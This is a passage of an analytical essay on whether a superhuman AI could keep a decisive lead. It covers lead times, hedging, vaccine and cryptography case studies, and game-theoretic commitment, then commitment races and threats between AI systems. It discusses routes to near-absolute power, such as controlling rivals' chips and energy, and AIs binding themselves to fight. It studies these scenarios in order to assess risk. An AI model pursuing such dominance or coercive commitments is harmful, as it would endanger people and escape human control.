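AI Impacts also corrects the argument about horizons. Chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but not the skill needed to do as well as possible, because good rules of thumb can be hard to find and use. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, so they would have to show that no such plan exists.

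Barak and Edelman's own essay contains some evidence against teams of humans and machines. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. Since DeepMind released AlphaZero, a much stronger program, there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. If the same happened in company strategy, a company with a human chief executive would lose to one without. Barak and Edelman would answer that chess has no hidden information or chaos.

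They had other reasons to doubt that a long-term AI would dominate, which depended on how AI systems learn. They thought it might be possible to extract useful short-term systems from a long-term one. They expected limits to what an AI could achieve without more computing power, so it could not improve itself indefinitely by rewriting its code. They also thought developers would mostly train AI on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, and that long-term goals would not reliably emerge from this.

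One reason for the last prediction was that *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding good results, gets harder as tasks get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods.

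These remarks about reinforcement learning are out of date. Developers have used it to train the reasoning models released since 2024, which work through problems in many steps, and METR's longest measured time horizon is now 27 hours. The arithmetic about dead ends is still correct, but the result depends heavily on how often the initial model hits one. A better model that hits a dead end in only 0.1% of steps finishes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, so each improvement makes it possible to train on longer tasks. Developers also now reward models for finishing whole tasks, so the claim that long-term goals will not emerge from short-term training applies to less of their work.

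The distinction between short-term and long-term goals has held up better. A 27-hour programming task with a checkable answer is still a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition. As they would expect, the models have difficulty deciding for themselves what counts as success, though this weakness in 2026 may not last.

### When would a lead survive?

Even if chaos keeps a superhuman AI's lead over humans small, the lead could matter if it lasted.

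An agent may keep its lead by responding faster than its rivals, which helps most when the response is mainly thinking. If a rival needs one day to work out what to build and 99 days to build it, an agent that thinks 100 times faster but builds at the same speed finishes less than a day ahead. If the rival needs 99 days of thinking and one of building, the agent finishes in about two days instead of 100. A fast thinker therefore has a much larger advantage in finding software flaws than in building power stations. Even then, it may not beat a rival that had already committed its resources to the outcome that occurred.

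An agent could also stay ahead by improving faster than its rivals, but the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities at its release on 9 November, against a previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was roughly four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2. Companies release models at different times, so a lead on the index partly reflects who released last.

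METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

A faster developer pulls away only until its rivals speed up too. Suppose two developers are level, and one starts to progress twice as fast. After a year, it is ahead by a year of progress at the old pace. But if the other developer also doubles its speed after six months, the gap stops growing at six months of progress at the old pace, or three months at the new one. Both pieces of evidence from November fit this second case, in which OpenAI speeds up at about the same time as Anthropic. They also fit a case in which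 Anthropic's advantage has not yet had time to appear on the index. The gap would keep growing only if the leader's better models sped up its research in a way that its rivals could not match.

If better AI needs more hardware as well as better ideas, as Barak and Edelman argue, a developer cannot pull away from its rivals through research alone. It also has to get more chips and electricity than they do, and it may be competing with them for the same supply.

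The most durable lead may therefore come from controlling what rivals need. Some large cloud companies have already secured memory chips through 2030 and 2031, so a newcomer with better models could still be short of memory. A leader that went further and kept chips and energy from everyone else would approach the near-absolute power at which Tarsney's theorems are most predictive. Others would have strong reasons to resist, and some also control things the leader needs, since few companies both make their own chips and generate their own electricity.

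Other advantages are harder for rivals to match. Smit and Trigeorgis list several that help a pioneer stay ahead, including customers who find it hard to switch, products that become more useful as more people adopt them, and designs that others cannot copy. An AI developer has some of these, but its rivals can hire its staff, read its papers and study its products.

In the example with 100 units, an agent facing three rivals that each bet on a different state gets 60 by holding. If it could stop all of them from betting, it would get 120, so it should be willing to give up as much as 60 to do so. But it would have to act before they committed, and so before it knew which state was coming.

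## Which events reward only those who committed beforehand?

An agent without rivals may also have to act before it knows what will happen, because the response it will need can take longer to build than the event allows. Dealing with other people adds a separate reason to act early, since a threat or promise may work only if the agent has visibly given up its alternatives before the others choose.

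### What money cannot hurry

*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) uses the term *time compression diseconomies* for getting less from the same total effort when it is squeezed into less time. The paper introduces the idea with a story about an English lord who tells an American visitor that a beautiful lawn needs good soil, the finest seed, regular watering and five centuries of upkeep. The visitor can easily arrange everything except the centuries. Similarly, a firm that spends at a steady rate on research learns more than one that spends twice as fast for half as long, and MBA students may learn less in one year than in two, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

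Dierickx and Cool compare a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub. The firm can open the tap at once, but the level rises only as the water runs in. Reputation and customers' trust also build up gradually, and nobody sells them. A reserve is therefore less flexible than it looks, because its owner can use it only to buy what others sell or to build what can be finished in time.

Suppose a team's monthly progress is the square root of its monthly spending, and the job needs 12 units of progress. If the team spends 1 a month, it finishes in 12 months at a total cost of 12. Doubling its spending to 2 a month only shortens the job to about eight and a half months. To finish in six months, it has to spend 4 a month, or 24 in total. In general, finishing in T months costs 144/T. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, a formal model of competing firms, also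 derives the extra cost of speed from diminishing returns to effort.

With enough money, the team in this example could meet any deadline, and could finish in one month for 144. But many real projects include steps that take a fixed time, such as waiting to see whether a treatment has side effects. The *lead time* of a response is the shortest time in which it could be built, regardless of spending. If four months of the job are unavoidable waiting, no reserve will help against an event that allows only three months to respond. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) discusses two such limits, the length of each cycle of work and how much an organisation can absorb at once.

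Dierickx and Cool point out that many processes show no time compression diseconomies, meaning they can be done faster without using more resources in total. For example, twice as many computers can test twice as many keys against an old cipher in the same time. An agent with a large reserve should worry most about responses that depend on slow physical or social processes.

### Vaccines before and during 2020

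COVID-19 vaccines seem at first to show how well adapting can work. None existed when the disease appeared, and Americans began receiving them about a year later, on 14 December 2020. No earlier vaccine had been developed so quickly. The US government ran the effort through a programme called Operation Warp Speed, and had committed about $13 billion to it by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors.

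But scientists had done some of the slowest work before 2020. Coronaviruses use a spike protein to enter human cells, and the spike changes shape in the process. Vaccines can produce a better immune response if they show the body the spike's earlier shape. While studying other coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, a disease first identified in 2012, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had already found two small changes that hold the spike in that shape, according to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* credits this research with making Moderna's rapid development possible. Moderna's vaccine uses mRNA, which gives the body's own cells instructions for making a protein. Scientists had worked on synthetic mRNA for decades, and began the first human trial of an mRNA flu vaccine of this kind in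 2015.

According to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*, research on MERS has not yet produced an approved vaccine against the disease, which has killed 947 of the 2,627 people with confirmed infections. But the scientists who did that research were better prepared for the related virus that causes COVID-19, and no amount of money could have bought those earlier years of work for anyone who started in January 2020.

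Companies usually wait for trial results before they manufacture a vaccine on a large scale, because they would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed. During the pandemic, the government committed to taking on some of that financial risk under Warp Speed so that manufacturing could start during the trials. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started manufacturing on a commercial scale, but regulators had authorised only two of the vaccines.

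Suppose the doses cost C to make, the vaccine works with probability s, and having the doses earlier is worth B. Starting early wastes C if the vaccine fails, so it is worthwhile if sB is greater than (1 − s)C. If s is 1/4, B must be more than three times C. COVID-19 had killed about 449,000 people in the United States by early February 2021, so having doses a few months earlier would almost certainly have been worth far more than the money wasted on failed ones. The government could therefore justify committing to a vaccine that would probably fail.

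Warp Speed also didn't need to know which vaccine would work. If six candidates each have an independent one-in-four chance of success, there is an 82% chance that at least one succeeds. It chose vaccines that stimulate the immune system in different ways, which made them less likely to all fail for the same reason.

Even this much money did not remove every delay. The programme had aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. Because of global demand, one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week. Companies saved time by running some animal studies and phases of the human trials side by side. But they still collected early safety data from small groups before starting the large trials, and the first two authorisations relied on about two months of monitoring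 after the second dose, which more money could not have shortened.

### Messages that someone has already copied

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

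People who rely on encryption have reason to change ciphers quickly even without an immediate threat, because anyone who intercepts an encrypted message today can store it until they can read it. Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* reports an NSA warning that attackers are already collecting messages for this purpose. Changing the cipher later protects new messages but not the copies attackers already have.

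Suppose an organisation needs each message to stay secret for ten years, and attackers will be able to break its cipher eight years from now. A message sent today will become readable two years too early. If the organisation takes three years to replace the cipher, the last message it sends under the old one will become readable five years too early. The organisation can keep every message secret for long enough only if the time needed to replace the cipher plus the time messages must stay secret is no longer than the time until attackers can break the old cipher.

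An organisation that waited until year eight and then replaced everything overnight would have exposed every message from the previous ten years that an attacker had stored. A new cipher cannot protect those messages, whereas a late vaccine still helps people who have not yet caught the disease. Replacement is also slow. Libnanews' *OpenAI and Anthropic advance their migration in the first half of 2027* points out that employees' computers, certificate providers and partners' servers do not all change at the same time.

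Attackers have to commit early too. They pay to store messages they may never be able to read, and only those who stored them will benefit if the cipher is broken. A superintelligence built in 2035 could read a message from 2026 only if somebody had kept a copy.

Cryptographers designed the replacement standards to resist future quantum computers, which could break some of today's ciphers. Because the standards use different mathematics, they do not share the weaknesses that the AI companies found. As with the research on MERS, preparing for one danger left people better prepared for another. General capability also helped, since the companies found the weaknesses with models they had not yet released, which gives defenders some time.

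### A hedge against state D

In the example with 100 units, an agent with a reserve can earn 120 in each of states A, B and C. We can add a fourth state, D, with probability q. In D the agent has too little time to build a response, so the reserve pays nothing. The agent can buy a *hedge* now that costs 10 in every state and pays 120 in D.

| | A, B or C occurs | D occurs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
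| Reserve only | 120 | 0 | 120 − 120q |
| Reserve and hedge | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The hedge is worth buying when 120q > 10, or when q is above 1/12 (about 8%). Break-even foresight is 0.75 − q for an agent with only a reserve and two-thirds for an agent that also has the hedge.

An agent that has not thought of D will compare 110 with 120 and reject the hedge. Its calculation is correct for the states on its list. Even if it suspects the list is incomplete, it doesn't know which hedge to buy, but it could hold a reserve without a particular event in mind.

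A long list doesn't solve the problem either. At most eleven states can each have a probability above 1/12. Suppose there are a hundred states like D, each with a probability of 0.5% and each needing its own hedge. There is a 50% chance that one of them occurs, but no single hedge is worth its price.

A capable agent could respond by preparing for a class of events. Suppose a broader hedge costs 10 and pays only 60, but pays in any of the hundred states. It is worth buying if the combined probability of those states exceeds 1/6, and here it is 1/2. Vaccine researchers do something similar when they study one virus from each of the main families that infect people. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* reports that earlier research on yellow fever, dengue and related viruses sped up development of Zika vaccine candidates.

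This is a strong reply because foreseeing that some new coronavirus may infect people is much easier than foreseeing when or which one. But somebody still has to think of the class and judge what its members have in common, and research on coronaviruses would not help in a banking crisis.

An agent can also make many small commitments and add to the ones that turn out to matter. Suppose the job that needs 12 units of progress has to be done in three months. Starting from nothing takes 144/3 = 48 units of resources. If the agent has already used 6 units of resources to do half the work, the remaining half takes 36/3 = 12. The early work therefore saves 36 units of resources if the event occurs, and is worthwhile if the event's probability exceeds 1/6.

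Early work loses value as knowledge goes out of date, which Dierickx and Cool call *asset erosion*. If half of it is useless by the time the event occurs, nine units are still to be done, at a cost of 27. The saving falls to 21, so the early work is worthwhile only if the event's probability exceeds 2/7. An agent with many small commitments has to keep renewing them, so they have a carrying cost, as a reserve does.

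Finally, the agent may be able to avoid the slow step altogether. Xerox once dominated the market for small and medium-sized photocopiers, partly because it had an extensive network of people to service the machines. Canon made part of that advantage obsolete by designing copiers that needed much less service, rather than trying to build its own network. A superhuman engineer might find many shortcuts like this, which is probably the best reason to think that lead times would constrain it less than they constrain people. But a given problem may not have a shortcut, and a better design cannot retrieve a message that an attacker has already copied.

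### When fewer options are better

The owner of a reserve in state D would like more options, but someone who is bargaining can do better with fewer. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so they won't believe the buyer who just refuses to pay more. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost them $22,000 in all, so they really would walk away. A seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

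The same thing can happen when a firm threatens to fight a rival that enters its market. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Firm gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Rival enters, firm shares the market | 5 | 5 |
| Rival enters, firm starts a price war | 2 | −2 |

The firm warns that it will start a price war if a rival enters. The rival can see that after it enters, the firm will get 5 by sharing the market and only 2 by fighting, so it ignores the warning and enters, and the firm gets 5. If the firm had made sharing impossible beforehand, the rival would have stayed out and the firm would have gotten 10. Having the option to share therefore leaves the firm 5 worse off.

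The dominance argument still holds for any given action by the rival, but the rival chooses its action after looking at the firm's menu.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) states that commitment is valuable only if it is credible. The other side must also find out in time that the option is gone. If the rival enters anyway, the firm has to fight and gets 2. If r is the probability that the rival sees and believes the commitment, the firm gets 10r + 2(1 − r) on average by committing, so it should commit only when r is above 3/8.

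Flexible resources are a poor way to make a threat credible. According to Dierickx and Cool, a firm can deter a rival by building a large factory or a loyal group of customers, since these take time to run down. The more slowly such an asset decays, the more credible the threat. Announcing how much it will produce does not deter the rival, because the firm can change its plan once the rival enters the market. Cash gives the firm the means to fight, but the firm could just as easily spend it on something else.

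Schelling wrote that intelligence, money and physical strength are "by no means universal advantages" in bargaining, and can even count against their owner. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is. Threats also fail against someone who cannot understand them, so a superintelligence that obviously understood every threat might receive more of them.

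Promises need commitment too. Suppose a borrower can turn a loan of 10 into 20 and has promised to repay 12. If the borrower can keep all 20 without consequences, nobody will lend, and the borrower gets nothing. If the lender can sue, the loan goes ahead and the borrower gains 8. Schelling points out that companies' legal rights include the right to be sued, which lets them make promises that other people will trust.

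Kreps's theory of flexibility leaves out cases like these because it assumes that a larger menu is never worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, drops this assumption. In their theory, an agent can want fewer options because commitment has strategic value, because some options are tempting, or because a long list is hard to think about. From the agent's preferences over menus, we can infer in which contingencies it wants flexibility and in which it wants commitment.

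Giving up an option can help or hurt, depending on what happens. Suppose a firm that gives up the option to share gains 5 if a rival is considering entry, and loses 1 otherwise because it can no longer cooperate with a harmless newcomer. It should give up the option if the chance of such a rival exceeds 1/6. As with the hedge against state D, though, the firm can make this calculation only if it has thought of the rival.

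### Racing to commit

If committing first wins, everyone wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applies this to future AI systems. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent will make threats if it expects them to work, and will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw away the steering wheel therefore wins, but if both do it at the same time, they crash.

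Kokotajlo mainly worries that agents will commit before they have thought carefully. Each would benefit if everyone took longer to think, but an agent that thinks longer may find that others have already made their demands. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas about what counts as a fair demand, so when they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

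The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a similar example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs compete for a resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Because each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

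Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither AI commits, each gets 50. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. An AI that thinks the other will commit with probability c expects 60(1 − c) from committing and 50(1 − c) + 40c from waiting, so it should commit if c is below 0.2. If each commits with probability 0.2, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. They then fight 4% of the time and get 48 each on average, less than the 50 each would get if neither could commit.

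Worse conflicts make agents more cautious about committing. If both AIs lose 100 when they fight, each should commit only if c is below 1/15, and they fight less than once in 200 times. Schelling made the same point about offers sent by letter. If two bargainers each sign a final offer before receiving the other's, neither can accept, but fear of this discourages them from signing.

The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that the AIs can always avoid a fight by making commitments that they will withdraw if their demands clash. An AI known to withdraw invites the other to make a high demand, so it may prefer to stand firm.

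Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to Kokotajlo that an agent doesn't have to give in just because someone else committed first. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 while the other thinks $5 each is fair. The second agent can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise refuse, leaving both with nothing. The first agent then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding $6. If it demands $9, the second agent agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9.

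This removes the incentive to demand too much, provided that the first agent knows the policy and cares about money. But if the first agent mistakenly believes that $6 is fair and will not accept less, one negotiation in six still fails. Kokotajlo accepted that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but he was not confident that the AI systems people actually build would. The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally defended the claim in its title. An April 2025 update reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument but maintained that the proposal might still stop a small clash between demands from becoming a disaster.

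### Can a capable agent bind itself?

An agent that can bind itself quickly and convincingly needs less advance warning, because it can commit when the other party appears. Schelling thought this was difficult for people and nations, who have no simple method that works everywhere. In his example of the house, the seller might find the person who took the buyer's bet and pay them to cancel it. Union leaders can stir up their members until the leaders cannot accept a low offer even if they want to, but this takes time, and management might not believe it.

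Software might do better, because other agents can read it. Economists have studied a game in which two players submit programs, and each program can read the other before it acts. If both submit a program that cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own, both cooperate, even if they meet only once and would each gain by cheating. If either player changes its program to cheat, the other's program refuses to cooperate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents might be able to condition their behaviour on each other's code in this way.

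In the simplest version, two programs that would both cooperate will refuse if one has an extra space in its code, which is why *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the early designs brittle. An agent could also change its code after the other side has read it, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing the code may be impractical. An AI developer that published its model would also give opponents a copy to practise against, which the attackers of KataGo needed.

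The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends *safe Pareto improvements*, its term for agreements that make conflict less destructive without changing what either side demands. In the example with two AIs, suppose they agree that if both demand 60%, they will settle by a method that gives each of them 45 instead of nothing. If each still commits 20% of the time, their average rises from 48 to 49.8. But committing is now always better than waiting, because it yields 60 instead of 50 if the other waits and 45 instead of 40 if the other commits. Both will therefore always commit and get 45, which is less than the original 48. For this reason the group studies conditions under which an agent will join such an agreement only if doing so does not encourage higher demands.

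It is unclear whether more capable AI systems will work this out for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects they probably will, but warns that AIs or their developers could rule out such agreements by mistake before anyone has considered them. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the idea, even with a lot of context. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes early tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely prevent these agreements.

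Agents that cannot bind themselves in one step can build trust gradually. In one of Schelling's examples, two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but neither wants to pay first. If each splits the donation into a hundred payments of $10,000 and they take turns, neither risks more than $10,000, and each payment shows that the payer values the rest of the agreement.

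This method takes time that may not be available. A hundred payments made a day apart take more than three months. Dierickx and Cool include trust and reputation among the assets that firms have to build up and cannot buy. If a newly built AI system with a large reserve and no history needed a reputation for keeping its word, it could not buy one that day.
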